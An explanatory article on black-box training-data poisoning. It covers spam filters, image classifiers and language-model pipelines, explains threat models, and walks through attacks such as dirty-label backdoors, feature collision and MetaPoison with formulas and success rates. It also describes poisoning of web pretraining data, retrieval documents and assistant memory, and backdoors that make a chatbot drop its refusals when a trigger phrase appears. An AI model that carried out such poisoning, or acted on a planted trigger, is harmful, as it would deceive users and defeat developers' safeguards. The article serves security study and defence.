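# Black-box attacks on training data: what an outsider can change with access to inputs, training data or outputs

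## How training data shape a model, and where outsiders can reach them

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. The attacker adds or alters examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and language models.

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights automatically. It runs the model on examples, measures how far its outputs are from those given in the examples, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. An image classifier trains this way on labelled photographs, and a language model trains on text by predicting each next word. The model can learn any pattern in the examples, whether it reflects the world or someone put it there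 deliberately.

Much training data comes from strangers. A black-box attacker cannot see a model's weights, architecture (its internal design) or training code, but may still have write access or query access. Write access is the ability to add or change examples that a model will later train on. Query access is the ability to submit inputs to a working model and see its outputs. In security research, a threat model is a description of an attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities.

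### Ten messages and a spam filter

A simple spam filter might give every message a score, with higher scores for more suspicious wording. It sets a threshold midway between the average scores of legitimate mail and spam in its training data, and blocks any message that scores at or above it. If the training data contain fifty legitimate messages that average 2 and fifty spam messages that average 8, the threshold is 5, so the filter blocks a spam message that scores 5.5.

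An attacker now adds ten messages to the training data, each scoring 14 and labelled legitimate. The legitimate scores, which totalled 100, now total 240 across sixty messages, an average of 4. The spam average stays at 8, so retraining moves the threshold to 6, and the spam message that scores 5.5 gets through.

The attacker never saw the model and could simply guess that text full of the usual marks of spam would score high. But the attack worked only because the filter's owner accepted ten false labels. Had the owner correctly labelled the ten messages as spam, the spam average would have risen to 9 and the threshold only to 5.5, and the filter would still block the message. Correct labels halve the damage here, but spam scoring 5.2 would now pass. Researchers call poisoned examples with wrong labels dirty-label poison, and those whose labels look right to a human checker clean-label poison.

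Experiments on poisoning often use two figures, the number of poisoned examples and the poisoning rate, which is the share of the training data that the attacker has poisoned. For the filter, the number is ten and the rate is ten in 110, or about 9%. If the filter had trained on 5,000 messages of each kind, the same ten would have moved its threshold by about a hundredth of a point. Diluting the poison with clean data protects a model that takes averages, but large neural networks do not work this way and may not get the same protection.

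The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker's chosen behaviour occurs. If the attacker sends 200 spam messages after the retraining and 30 get through, the rate is 15%. Some of those 30 would have scored below 5 and got through without the poisoning, so judging the attack's effect requires the same measurement on an unpoisoned filter.

A careful owner would refuse to train on a "legitimate" message that scores 14. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, worked out what a refusal of this kind costs the attacker. Their system is a detector of unusual events. It draws a ball of fixed radius around the average of its training data, treats everything inside as normal, and adds to its training data only points that it has already classified as normal. An attacker who wants it to accept some forbidden point has to move the ball there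 in steps: plant points at the edge of the ball on the side facing the goal, wait for retraining to shift the centre, and plant again at the new edge. The points from earlier rounds stay in the average and hold it back. If the detector starts with N honest points, moving its centre by D radii takes at least

N × (e^D − 1)

planted points. With 100 honest points, that comes to about 172 for one radius, 639 for two and 1,909 for three. Barreno and colleagues gave their attacker complete knowledge of the detector and let no honest data arrive during the attack, so these are minimum costs, and a black-box attacker working against ordinary traffic should expect to pay more. The admission rule does not make the attack impossible, though, and they warn that gradual attacks of this kind may be hard to detect.

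### Attacks on training and attacks on a finished model

Spam filters and worm detectors were the first systems that researchers studied in this way. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. It targeted software that generated signatures for worms, malicious programs that spread by themselves. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. Its designers wrote spam full of words from ordinary mail. These messages were correctly labelled as spam, but a filter that trained on them began to block legitimate mail. In both cases, the researchers assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the target.

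In 2006, Barreno and colleagues divided attacks into causative and exploratory, a division that much of the later literature follows. A causative attack alters the training process through influence over the training data. An exploratory attack targets the finished model, for instance by probing it to find an intrusion that it already lets through. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, a paper on a standard family of classifiers, uses both terms. The 2006 taxonomy also separates attacks aimed at one particular input from those aimed at any input that works, and attacks on integrity from attacks on availability. An attack breaches integrity by getting something harmful past the system, and availability by causing so many errors that the owner has to switch the system off. The ten planted messages above are a causative attack on integrity, and the 2008 attack on spam filters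 was a causative attack on availability.

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts poisoning into three types by its effect on the trained model. Indiscriminate poisoning raises the error rate on inputs in general. Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify specific inputs chosen by the attacker. Backdoor poisoning plants a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. For example, an attacker can add a small patch to some of an image classifier's training images and label them all with the same wrong class. The model learns to associate the patch with that class and mislabels any later image that contains it. Triggers can be subtler than a patch. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack on face recognition that used sunglasses and earrings as triggers.

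A backdoored model can score normally on a standard test because the test inputs do not contain the trigger. But the attacker must change the training data to plant the backdoor and later change an input to use it. In the classification by Vassilev and colleagues, which covers models that predict labels or values, backdoor attacks are the only ones that require control of both the training data and the input.

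### From web page to answer

A language model's training data pass through a long series of steps, and few developers publish all of them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every step for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory.

**Collection.** The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, taken between 2013 and the end of 2024. The team then added academic PDFs, computer code, mathematical texts and encyclopedias. Other developers use the same archive. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), on models small enough to run on a phone, lists three large training sets (Dolma 3 CC, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu) that all come from Common Crawl. Removing duplicates within and between its sources cut 11.6% of its text, most of which was overlap among the Common Crawl sets. A single planted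 page can therefore end up in the training data of several developers who have never shared data.

Ettinger and colleagues filtered their web documents by length, symbols, repetition, spam phrases and language, which left 38.7 billion. Removing exact and near copies reduced these to 9.7 billion, so an attacker gains little by posting the same page on a thousand sites. The team then used a classifier to rank the remaining documents by quality within each topic. They discarded the bottom 40% and repeated the best pages up to seven times, so a planted page that seemed to be of high quality could appear several times in the training data. None of these steps checks whether a page is true or who wrote it. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a similar sequence for a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), with two steps more closely related to security: blocking web domains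 already known to be malicious, and using a model to look for prohibited content.

The quality classifier also has its own training data. For Olmo 3, the classifier's examples of good text included WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between people and ChatGPT. Members of the public therefore had a small influence on which pages the filter kept, although there is no sign that anyone used it for an attack.

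**Pretraining.** The model then trains on the filtered text and gains its general knowledge of language and facts. Olmo 3's pretraining mixture contained 5.93 trillion tokens, 76.1% of them from Common Crawl. Wikipedia and Wikibooks, where volunteers watch for vandalism, supplied 0.04%. A further stage, midtraining, used 100 billion tokens of selected and machine-written text, including question-and-answer pairs built from Reddit posts.

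**Post-training.** A pretrained model continues text, and further training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good answers. Preference tuning makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The ratings come from people or, at many laboratories now, from another model. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts and a scoring procedure rewards the good ones.

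Accounts differ on how far outsiders can reach into post-training because they cover different attackers. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) argues that anyone can put text on the web, whereas attacks on later stages assume access that ordinary web participants do not have. Vassilev and colleagues point out that developers may deliberately gather instructions and ratings from large numbers of people. A blogger has no way into a private set of ratings, but a hired rater does. Someone can also reach post-training by contributing to a public set of instructions that a developer downloads.

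Separate checks on each stage can also miss a combined attack. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes experiments in which one attacker poisoned the fine-tuning examples and another poisoned the preference data. In one common training sequence, the attack succeeded only when both datasets were poisoned.

**Deployment and retrieval.** After deployment, a model's weights normally stay fixed while it produces outputs from users' inputs. Many products also use retrieval, in which software fetches documents related to the user's question from the web or a company's files and adds them to the input. The model receives the developer's instructions, the question and the fetched documents as one stream of text. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security problems of language-model products to this lack of separate channels.

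**Return.** Developers may save conversations and ratings and use them in a later round of training, which closes the loop.

### Three places to touch

An outsider can reach a model through its training data, its inputs and its outputs. Anyone with write access to the training data can change them, and the easiest route is the public web. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker with only the means of an ordinary internet user, who can post comments under other people's articles but has no control over which pages a crawler visits or a filter keeps. Anyone who can use the product can change its inputs, and so can someone who never uses it but can edit a document it will fetch. Reading outputs doesn't change the model, but it does give an attacker information. Barreno and colleagues observed that an attacker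 can map what a system accepts when it returns "Request denied", and that a few well-chosen probes may be enough for someone who knows the learning algorithm.

Poisoned training data change the model's weights, so they can affect every user. Deleting the planted page after training does not undo this, and the developer may have to retrain the model. However, the attack is slow and uncertain. The web text for Olmo 3 ended in December 2024, and the models appeared about a year later. A page planted in the spring of 2025 was therefore too late to be included, and one planted in 2024 had to pass every filter.

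A poisoned document in a retrieval system does not change the model's weights. It can work as soon as the software indexes it, affects only answers to questions that cause the software to retrieve it, and stops having an effect when somebody removes it. Some assistants also keep a memory, a store of notes from earlier conversations that the software adds to later inputs. A false note there can distort many answers to one user without any training. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, therefore object to using "poisoning" without qualification, because people apply it to altered pretraining data, retrieval documents and memories alike. A planted document also doesn't fit neatly into the split between causative and exploratory attacks. It leaves training alone, as an exploratory attack does, but it stays in the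 system and can affect answers to other people's questions.

A message to a chatbot ordinarily affects one conversation, but if the developer keeps it for the next round of training, the sender has added to the training data and may have a lasting influence on the model. Vassilev and colleagues document real-world poisonings of an early chatbot, a spam filter and a malware-scanning service. All of them happened after release, while operators were still updating the systems on incoming data.

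## What black-box means when the target is the training data

In a threat model, "black-box" describes only what the attacker knows and leaves open the attacker's goals and abilities. For example, someone who edits a web page before a crawler collects it may change a language model without knowing who is training it. A contractor who labels images for a company may know which model the company uses but be unable to add an image. Poisoning papers differ in the knowledge, goals and abilities they assume, though they often use the same word.

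### Goals, capabilities and knowledge

Vassilev and colleagues treat the three separately. The attacker goals they list include compromising integrity, availability and privacy, where a privacy attack extracts training data or details of the model. For systems that generate text or images, they add misuse, where the attacker bypasses the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce. Poisoning can serve any of these goals. For example, a backdoor can make a chatbot stop refusing harmful requests that contain a certain phrase.

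For models that predict labels or values, the taxonomy has six capabilities:

- Training data control: the attacker has write access to some of the training examples.
- Label control: the attacker can also decide which label a planted example carries. The taxonomy lists this in reverse, as a "label limit" on attackers who cannot.
- Model control: the attacker can change the model's weights directly.
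- Source code control: the attacker can change the training program or a software library that it uses.
- Test data control: the attacker can alter inputs that the finished model receives.
- Query access: the attacker can use the finished model.

The list for generative systems has only four entries. It keeps control of training data, control of the model and query access, and adds resource control, the ability to change documents or web pages that the system will fetch while it answers. Labels have no separate entry, although ratings serve much the same purpose in preference tuning.

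A separate scale describes how much the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data, architecture and training settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing. Gray-box attackers fall in between. They might know the architecture but not the weights, know the model but not the training data, or have data similar to the training set.

These definitions suit attacks on a finished model better than attacks on training. A black box has hidden workings, but an outsider can probe it by giving it inputs and observing its outputs. Someone who poisons training data usually acts before the model exists, so they have nothing to probe and must guess how a developer will train it.

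### The attacker's problem as an equation

Let D be the defender's clean training data, P the attacker's planted examples and m the largest number of examples that the attacker can plant. The defender pools the two sets and runs a training algorithm A on them, which produces the model A(D ∪ P). Let S be the attack success rate on that model. An attacker who knows both D and A has to solve this problem:

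choose P, with |P| ≤ m, to maximise S(A(D ∪ P))

This is a bilevel optimisation problem, in which the attacker adjusts the data to steer the training algorithm, which in turn adjusts the weights to fit that data. Scoring a single candidate P exactly takes a complete training run, and the attacker may want to compare thousands. Researchers have developed such attacks for support vector machines, linear regression and neural networks, but Vassilev and colleagues note that the methods may require white-box access to the model and its training data.

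A black-box attacker doesn't know A. The developer might choose any of several architectures, train for a longer or shorter time, and start from different random weights. The attacker therefore needs a P that works across many plausible algorithms:

choose P, with |P| ≤ m, to maximise the average of S(A(D ∪ P)) over the plausible A

Suppose the developer is equally likely to use any of three algorithms. One poison set would succeed 95% of the time against the first algorithm, 20% against the second and 5% against the third, an average of 40%. Another would succeed 60%, 55% and 50% of the time, an average of 55%. The first set is better if the attacker knows that the developer will use the first algorithm. Without that knowledge, the second set is better both on average and in the worst case, where it succeeds 50% of the time rather than 5%. If the dataset D is also unknown, the attacker has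 to average over plausible datasets too. In practice, attackers test candidate poison sets on a surrogate, a model of their own that stands in for the target.

The equation leaves out some limits on P. A backdoor is of little use if it spoils the model's ordinary performance, because the owner will notice and retrain. Papers on backdoors therefore usually require accuracy on clean inputs to stay close to normal. The attacker may also be unable to choose labels. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence service but antivirus software assigns the label. Such an attacker controls only the input in each training pair. If the developer filters its data, the model trains only on the part of P that passes the filter.

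Some attackers skip the optimisation. The ten messages that moved the spam filter's threshold didn't require it. Vassilev and colleagues describe label flipping, or planting wrong labels, as a simple black-box strategy, but caution that degrading a model as a whole may take a large percentage of poisoned examples.

### Different attackers under the same name

*Diversity Matters* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes its backdoor attack on image classifiers as black-box. The attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture, weights or training procedure, but holds the entire clean training set and can edit it before the victim trains. The attack depends on that access. The attacker runs every image outside the target class through a public encoder, a network that turns similar images into similar lists of numbers. A clustering algorithm then uses these lists to divide the images into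 as many groups as there are images to poison. The attacker takes the most central image from each group, adds the trigger and changes the label to the target class.

The reasoning is that a model learns less about the trigger from twenty poisoned pictures of similar dogs than from twenty pictures spread across the dataset. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, Yang and colleagues poisoned just 20 images, or 0.04% of the training set. Their attack's success rate averaged 96.30% over three datasets and two kinds of trigger. By Vassilev and colleagues' definitions, this attacker would count as gray-box, because knowledge of the training data is a large part of what a white-box attacker has.

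In *The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026), the black-box attacker has no direct knowledge of the victim's task, model or data. The attacker works with public models and public or synthetic data, and gets poisoned images into the victim's training set, for example through a crowdsourced collection. The attack exploits the thinly populated regions between classes, where a few relabelled examples can shift a classifier's decisions. Feng and colleagues report success rates of at least 90% with a poisoning rate of 0.01% or less. Their definition of black-box is hard to take quite literally, because an attacker who labels the poison to make a model mistake one thing for another must at least expect the victim's task to include the target label.

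In *Token by Token, Compromised*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) use the term differently again. They study models that produce text and images in one continuous sequence, and they call poisoning the training data black-box and tampering with the model itself white-box. Their data poisoner plants two kinds of pairs. One links a prompt containing a trigger word to an image containing a particular logo, and the other links images with that logo to a promotional text. After training, the trigger word leads the model to draw the logo, and the logo, now in the model's context, leads it to write the text. The data poisoner doesn't see the weights but relies on the victim's model taking its own images as input. The white-box attacker trains a backdoored model and publishes it for others to download. The two terms therefore mostly separate what the attackers can change, and a data poisoner who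 knew every detail of the architecture would not clearly fit either one.

Success rates from these papers cannot be ranked against each other. Braun and colleagues report an average of 63.1% for data poisoning, with 1% of the training samples altered, and 55% for the attack with access to the model's weights. The two figures come from different models, JanusPro and Liquid, so they don't show that such access makes an attack weaker. Neither figure is comparable with the 96.30% above, because getting a classifier to pick one wrong label from a fixed list is a different task from getting a generator to draw a logo and then praise it.

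The same attack can produce very different figures in different papers. BadNets is an early backdoor attack that uses a small patch as its trigger. Feng and colleagues list it as needing a poisoning rate of 7% to exceed 90% success. Yang and colleagues used BadNets for half of their main experiments, at rates between 0.04% and 0.25%, and still averaged 96.30% success across all the main experiments. Those rates are 28 to 175 times lower than 7%. Their careful choice of images accounts for some of the difference. In a fair comparison, with every method tested under the same conditions, theirs beat the strongest of six other ways of choosing images by an average of 4.60 percentage points. That gain is too small to explain the whole difference, which leaves details such as the dataset, the patch and the training settings to explain the rest.

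The attacks also differ in how poison enters the dataset. Feng and colleagues add poisoned examples to the clean ones, while Yang and colleagues replace clean images with poisoned versions of the same images. At such low poisoning rates, this hardly affects the proportion of poisoned data, but it does affect the access an attacker needs. Anyone can post a new picture online, whereas replacing someone else's picture in a published dataset requires control over the dataset or where the picture is stored.

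### What each kind of attack requires

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) offers a more detailed alternative to a single label. It rates the risks that a particular kind of attacker, such as an employee, a customer or an outsider, poses to a particular machine-learning system. It lists 18 factors that affect whether an attack is feasible and marks which matter for each type of attack. The table below condenses this mapping to the kinds of access an attacker needs.

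| Attack | Change training examples | Influence labels | Submit or alter inputs after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning with wrong labels | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clean-label poisoning | Yes | No | No |
| Backdoor with wrong labels | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clean-label backdoor | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evasion (misleading a finished model with an altered input) | No | No | Yes |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | No | No | Yes |

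The black-box versions of these attacks have further requirements. Some are interactive, so the attacker has to see the model's decisions or confidence scores. Others are transferable, meaning the attacker prepares them on a different model, and for these the framework requires either the training data or similar data. Most of the mapping does not cover an attacker who has no feedback and no idea what the training data look like.

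To rate feasibility, Shapira and colleagues score each factor from 0 to 1 and multiply the scores of the factors an attack needs. For example, a shop might train a model on its customers' product reviews. Posting a review is easy and might score 0.8, while influencing labels is hard and might score 0.1. If every other factor scores 1, poisoning with wrong labels scores 0.08 because it needs both, and clean-label poisoning scores 0.8 because it needs only the ability to post reviews. If outsiders could not post reviews at all, the first factor would be zero and so would both products. The framework also sets an attack's final risk score to zero when the attack's basic assumption fails, as when a white-box attack is aimed at a system whose design is secret and whose outputs reveal nothing about its inner workings.

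This is a useful way to see which restriction would stop which attack, but the final risk scores deserve less trust. The framework multiplies together rescaled feasibility, a harm score and a success rate taken from published experiments. When no experiment matches the system exactly, it uses progressively looser matches and gives them less weight, which brings back the problem of comparing rates from unlike settings. A language model extracted the success rates from the papers, and when Shapira and colleagues checked 50 of its records by hand, the average accuracy score was 0.8.

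### Four cases that are hard to classify

A paid annotator controls the labels but not the examples, the reverse of a clean-label attacker. An annotator who sees only a queue of images or chatbot answers is a black-box attacker with respect to the model, despite working for the company directly or through a contractor. They know only a fraction of the training data and nothing about the weights or code. An annotator who also writes model answers controls whole examples.

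Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses. If a domain on the list expires, whoever buys it can decide what later downloaders receive from it. Vassilev and colleagues treat this as data poisoning. Unlike someone posting on a random forum, the buyer knows that the dataset includes these addresses, but may know nothing about the models that will train on it. If the list supplies a fixed caption for each image, the buyer can change the images but not the captions, which limits them to a clean-label attack.

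A user who votes on a chatbot's answers has query access. The user also has write access if the developer trains on the votes, because each vote then works as a label. The user may never learn whether the developer does this. Similarly, Shapira and colleagues' questionnaire for a system that scores product reviews gives readers' feedback on whether a review was helpful as an example of influencing labels. The chatbot user has more control than the review reader because the user also writes the question. But the model still writes the answer, so the user can reward bad answers only if the model produces some.

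Customers who upload their own data to fine-tune a company's model are the hardest case to classify. Vassilev and colleagues list public fine-tuning services under model control, alongside openly downloadable weights, because the customer's data change the weights. Yet the customer may never see the weights or training code and acts only by supplying examples. By the usual test of knowledge, an attacker in this position is black-box, but has unusual power. The attacker writes the whole fine-tuning set, including the answers, can query the model before and after fine-tuning, and can try again. The limit m in the equation matters little here, since nobody else contributes to D at this stage. The damage is usually narrower, because the customer gets a separate version of the model. A malicious customer mostly gains a way to remove the model's refusals, which Vassilev and colleagues class as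 misuse. An honest customer who uploads a dataset that somebody else has poisoned is a victim of ordinary data poisoning.

### Whether published attackers are too strong

Many attacks in the literature assume access that few real attackers have. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compares the assumptions in research papers with a survey of 271 people who worked with AI in industry. Participants reported who could access their systems' training data, inputs, outputs and weights. Only 6.6% said that third parties could access their training data. A backdoor attacker also needs to supply inputs, and 4.7% said third parties could access both.

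The research papers assumed much more. Of the 16 poisoning papers compared, 13 altered 10% to 30% of the training data and three altered more. Of 32 backdoor papers, 20 altered 10% to 30%. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is "often too generous with the attacker". They found a similar mismatch for attacks that query a finished model. Most such attacks on classifiers needed 100 to 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of participants reported that range, because companies tended to allow either very few queries or an unlimited number.

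However, the 6.6% figure covers only direct access to the final dataset. An outsider can also tamper with public data before a company collects them. Among participants whose training data were closed to third parties, 17.4% took more than half of those data from public sources, and 47.1% took none. The public share of a company's data is an upper limit on what an attacker could alter this way, since nobody controls all the public sources a company uses. Poisoning can also come through a third-party model, and 48.1% of participants said they fine-tuned such models. If someone planted a backdoor in the public data used to train the original model, a company that fine-tunes it can inherit the backdoor even when its own data are closed to outsiders.

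The survey also has limited relevance to today's large language models. It ran from April to July 2023, and Grosse and colleagues did not send it to people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT. More than a third of the participants came from companies with fewer than 50 employees. The results describe ordinary industrial systems fairly well, but provide little evidence about a developer that trains on trillions of words from the web.

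Recent attacks have answered part of the criticism by using far less poison. The CIFAR-10 experiment used 20 images, a tiny fraction of what most of the older papers assumed. But Yang and colleagues kept the number low by letting their attacker choose from the whole training set, which is hardly more realistic than earlier assumptions about what an attacker knows. An attacker who can add 20 images to a public collection may not be able to read the rest of the developer's training data.

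Apruzzese and colleagues make a different complaint in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. A gradient shows which small changes to an input would most move the model's output in a chosen direction, and computing it exactly requires the model's weights. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese's collaboration between industry and academia could not identify any attacker who had used gradients to craft a real-world attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites their work in support of a similar view of network intrusion detectors, which look for signs of hacking in network traffic. It argues that outsiders have neither the gradients nor a ready way to query these detectors, and that the practical attacks are simple, blind changes to the traffic.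 Most defences against gradient-based attacks would then use a lot of resources to address an unlikely problem.

Both of those papers concern evasion, but the known cases of real poisoning fit the same pattern. The attackers relied on volume. Those who tried to corrupt Gmail's spam filter sent millions of emails, according to Vassilev and colleagues, and those who poisoned a malware-scanning service submitted many near-copies of the same ransomware. Still, a lack of known cases is weak evidence, because a successful backdoor leaves ordinary performance almost unchanged and its victim may never find it.

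Attackers can also search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who follows the same search as a gradient-based attack but tries random changes and keeps the best. This is less efficient because gradients show which changes matter most. Random search works less well for poisoning. Someone who alters an input can test many versions on the trained model, but each test of a poison set requires the victim to retrain, so the attacker has to test on a surrogate model.

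The main argument for white-box research is that it tests protections regardless of what real attackers do today. Vassilev and colleagues give this as the chief reason for studying attackers with full knowledge. A protection that works only while nobody understands it can fail suddenly when a developer publishes its methods, an employee leaves, or an outsider works out the design from the model's answers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a 2018 study of defences against altered inputs, shows how easily researchers can be misled. Several defences had seemed strong because standard gradient-based attacks failed against them, but new attacks designed for them got past seven of the nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year.

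The same reasoning applies to training data. A filter that withstands an attacker who knows its rules should also withstand one who has to guess them, so the minimum effort that Barreno and colleagues calculated for a fully informed attacker is useful to a defender.

But this argument only justifies generous assumptions about what attackers know. It is prudent to expect them to learn how a system works, and for Olmo 3 they can read the full training recipe. That doesn't mean they can rewrite 30% of its training data. The objection to gradients is mostly about knowledge and method, so a defender has good reason to set it aside when testing a protection. Grosse and colleagues' objection to the amount of altered data is about capability, so it still applies. A defender can limit capability directly by deciding who may add examples, who may label them and whose votes count, and those limits still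 hold after the attacker has read the design.

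## Poisoning a model the attacker has never seen

How much an attacker must know about a model depends largely on who labels the data. An attacker who can plant examples with wrong labels can teach a false rule to almost any model that fits its training data well. If someone else labels the examples correctly, the attacker can change only their content. Which changes succeed then depends on the model being trained, and a black-box attacker has to guess what that model is. Researchers have studied both situations mainly with image classifiers.

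### Wrong labels and an easy pattern

The poisoned pictures in a dirty-label backdoor share little except the trigger pattern and the wrong label, called the target label. The simplest way for a model to predict that label is therefore to detect the pattern. This reasoning doesn't depend on the model's architecture.

Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, express the idea as a formula for a classifier that fits its training data perfectly. Let ρ be the poisoning rate, p(x) the frequency of an input x in the clean data, p′(x) its frequency among the poisoned examples, and c(x) the probability that a clean example of x has the target label. The classifier gives x the target label with probability

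[(1 − ρ) p(x) c(x) + ρ p′(x)] / [(1 − ρ) p(x) + ρ p′(x)]

If the pattern never occurs in clean data, p(x) is zero for every picture that contains it, and the probability is 1 however small ρ is. If the pattern does occur in clean data, the probability depends on how many clean and poisoned examples contain it. Suppose 50 poisoned pictures show a certain pair of glasses under a manager's name, and 10 clean pictures show other people in the same glasses. A classifier that used only the glasses would give the manager's name a probability of 50/60, or 83%. The number of pictures without the glasses makes no difference. Real networks don't fit their data perfectly, though, and may fail to learn a pattern that appears only a few times.

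Chen, Liu and colleagues tested such attacks on face recognition in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017). Their attacker knew neither the model nor the rest of the training data. The researchers split about 600,000 video stills of 1,283 people into separate sets for training, poisoning and testing. In the simplest attack, the attacker wants the system to mistake one person for another. They make five slightly noisy copies of one photograph of the first person and label them with the second person's name. The average person in the dataset had about 470 pictures, so five make up roughly 1% of the examples under one name. In all ten repetitions, the trained model gave the wrong name to the original photograph and to 20 new noisy copies. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% without poisoning.

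A second attack was meant to let through anyone wearing the right glasses. Chen and colleagues pasted glasses onto 57 pictures of various people, labelled them all with the target's name, and reached a success rate of about 90% on other faces. They also found that a trigger pattern could be fainter in training than in use. They mixed a pattern of random noise into 115 training pictures at 20% strength, which made it hard to see. The backdoor then worked 97.43% of the time when the attacker used the pattern at 50% strength, but only 1.83% of the time at 10%.

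Some patterns nearly failed, such as a faint version of large black-framed glasses, which succeeded only 7.25% of the time with 57 poisoned pictures. Chen and colleagues suggest that thin frames change less of the face than sunglasses do, which makes the association harder to learn. With 577 poisoned pictures, still about 0.1% of the data, the success rate exceeded 90% for every pair of glasses they tried.

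The best pattern also varied with the model. Against a network trained from scratch, a cartoon image blended into 230 pictures gave an attack success rate of 95.70%. Against a second network, already trained on clean faces and with only its final layer retrained, the same cartoon needed 1,154 pictures to reach 92.70%. The noise pattern was easier to plant in the second network, where 11 pictures were enough for 99.86%. A black-box attacker therefore can't tell in advance which pattern will need the fewest examples, but can often make up for a poor choice by adding more.

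### Correct labels and hidden features

Often the attacker cannot control the labels, because a reviewer will label a photograph of a dog "dog" whoever posted it. The attacker could still add a trigger to dog pictures, but a model that already recognises dogs gains little by learning the trigger. One kind of clean-label backdoor attack therefore distorts each picture slightly to make its real content harder for a model to classify, and then adds the trigger.

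Other clean-label attacks are targeted and have no trigger. The attacker picks one image, the target, and never alters it. For example, a smuggler might want a luggage scanner to classify a particular bag as safe.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, did this with a method called feature collision. Most of a classifier's layers turn an image into a list of numbers, known as its features, and the final layer draws boundaries between classes in the space of features. Two images with nearly the same features will usually get the same label, even if they look quite different to a person. Suppose the target t is a picture of a fish that the attacker wants the model to call a dog. The attacker takes a real picture of a dog, b, and searches for an image x that minimises

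‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f(x) stands for the features of x. The first term pulls the features towards those of the fish, the second keeps the picture looking like the dog, and β sets the balance between them. A reviewer labels the result "dog". During training, the final layer has to shift its boundary to put this odd dog on the dog side, and the fish goes with it because its features are almost identical.

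Shafahi and colleagues first attacked a classifier that was built on a public network and trained only its final layer. A single poisoned image succeeded in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target. This was easier because the final layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image exactly, including the poisoned one. When all the layers were trained, the early ones changed so that the poisoned dog and the fish no longer had similar features, and the boundary hardly moved. The attack then needed about 50 poisoned images, each with a faint copy of the target laid over it, to reach success rates of up to 60%.

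This attacker needs the victim's network and its weights, but not the victim's training data. That is plausible when a company builds on a well-known public network and leaves its early layers unchanged. With any other network the attack may fail, because two images with the same features in one network can have very different features in another. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) proposes using several surrogate networks at once, with distances rescaled so that no single network dominates the search, in the hope that a poisoned image that works in all of them will also work in one the attacker has never seen.

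### Simulating the victim's training

When the victim trains from scratch, there are no fixed features for a poison to collide with. The attacker then faces the full bilevel problem, in which testing each candidate poison exactly takes a complete training run. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) found in *MetaPoison* that looking only two training steps ahead is a workable shortcut.

The attacker keeps 24 surrogate networks, each at a different stage of training. The attacker copies each one, trains the copy for two steps on data that include the current poison, and measures how far the copy still is from giving the target the wrong label. The attacker then uses calculus to find which small changes to the poisoned pixels would have reduced that distance, on average over all 24 networks. After making those changes, the attacker trains each surrogate a little further and restarts any that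 have finished training. The attacker repeats this process 60 times. With only one surrogate, the poison fit that network's current weights too closely and didn't work on networks that started from different random weights.

Huang and colleagues altered 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, and their attack succeeded 40% to 90% of the time, depending on the architecture and the classes involved. Feature collision never succeeded in the same setting. Poison made on ResNet20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on two other architectures, but poison made on VGG13 worked much less well on ResNet20. Huang and colleagues suggest that the VGG13 poison may have been more specialised because VGG13 lacks batch normalisation, a step that rescales values inside a network.

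They also tested the attack on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trained models on customers' data without revealing the architecture or training method. They uploaded CIFAR-10 with poisoned dog pictures made using ResNet20 and trained 20 models, two for each of ten target birds. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, more than 15% of the attacks succeeded. This was good evidence that the attack transfers to an unknown model, though with only 20 models, the rate is based on a handful of successes. The researchers also acted as both attacker and customer, and had the whole clean dataset when they made the poison.

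### Imitating a forbidden example

MetaPoison is slow because it looks ahead in 24 networks. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Witches' Brew* that it would need more than 500 days on a graphics processor to poison ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. Their own method, gradient matching, took less than four hours.

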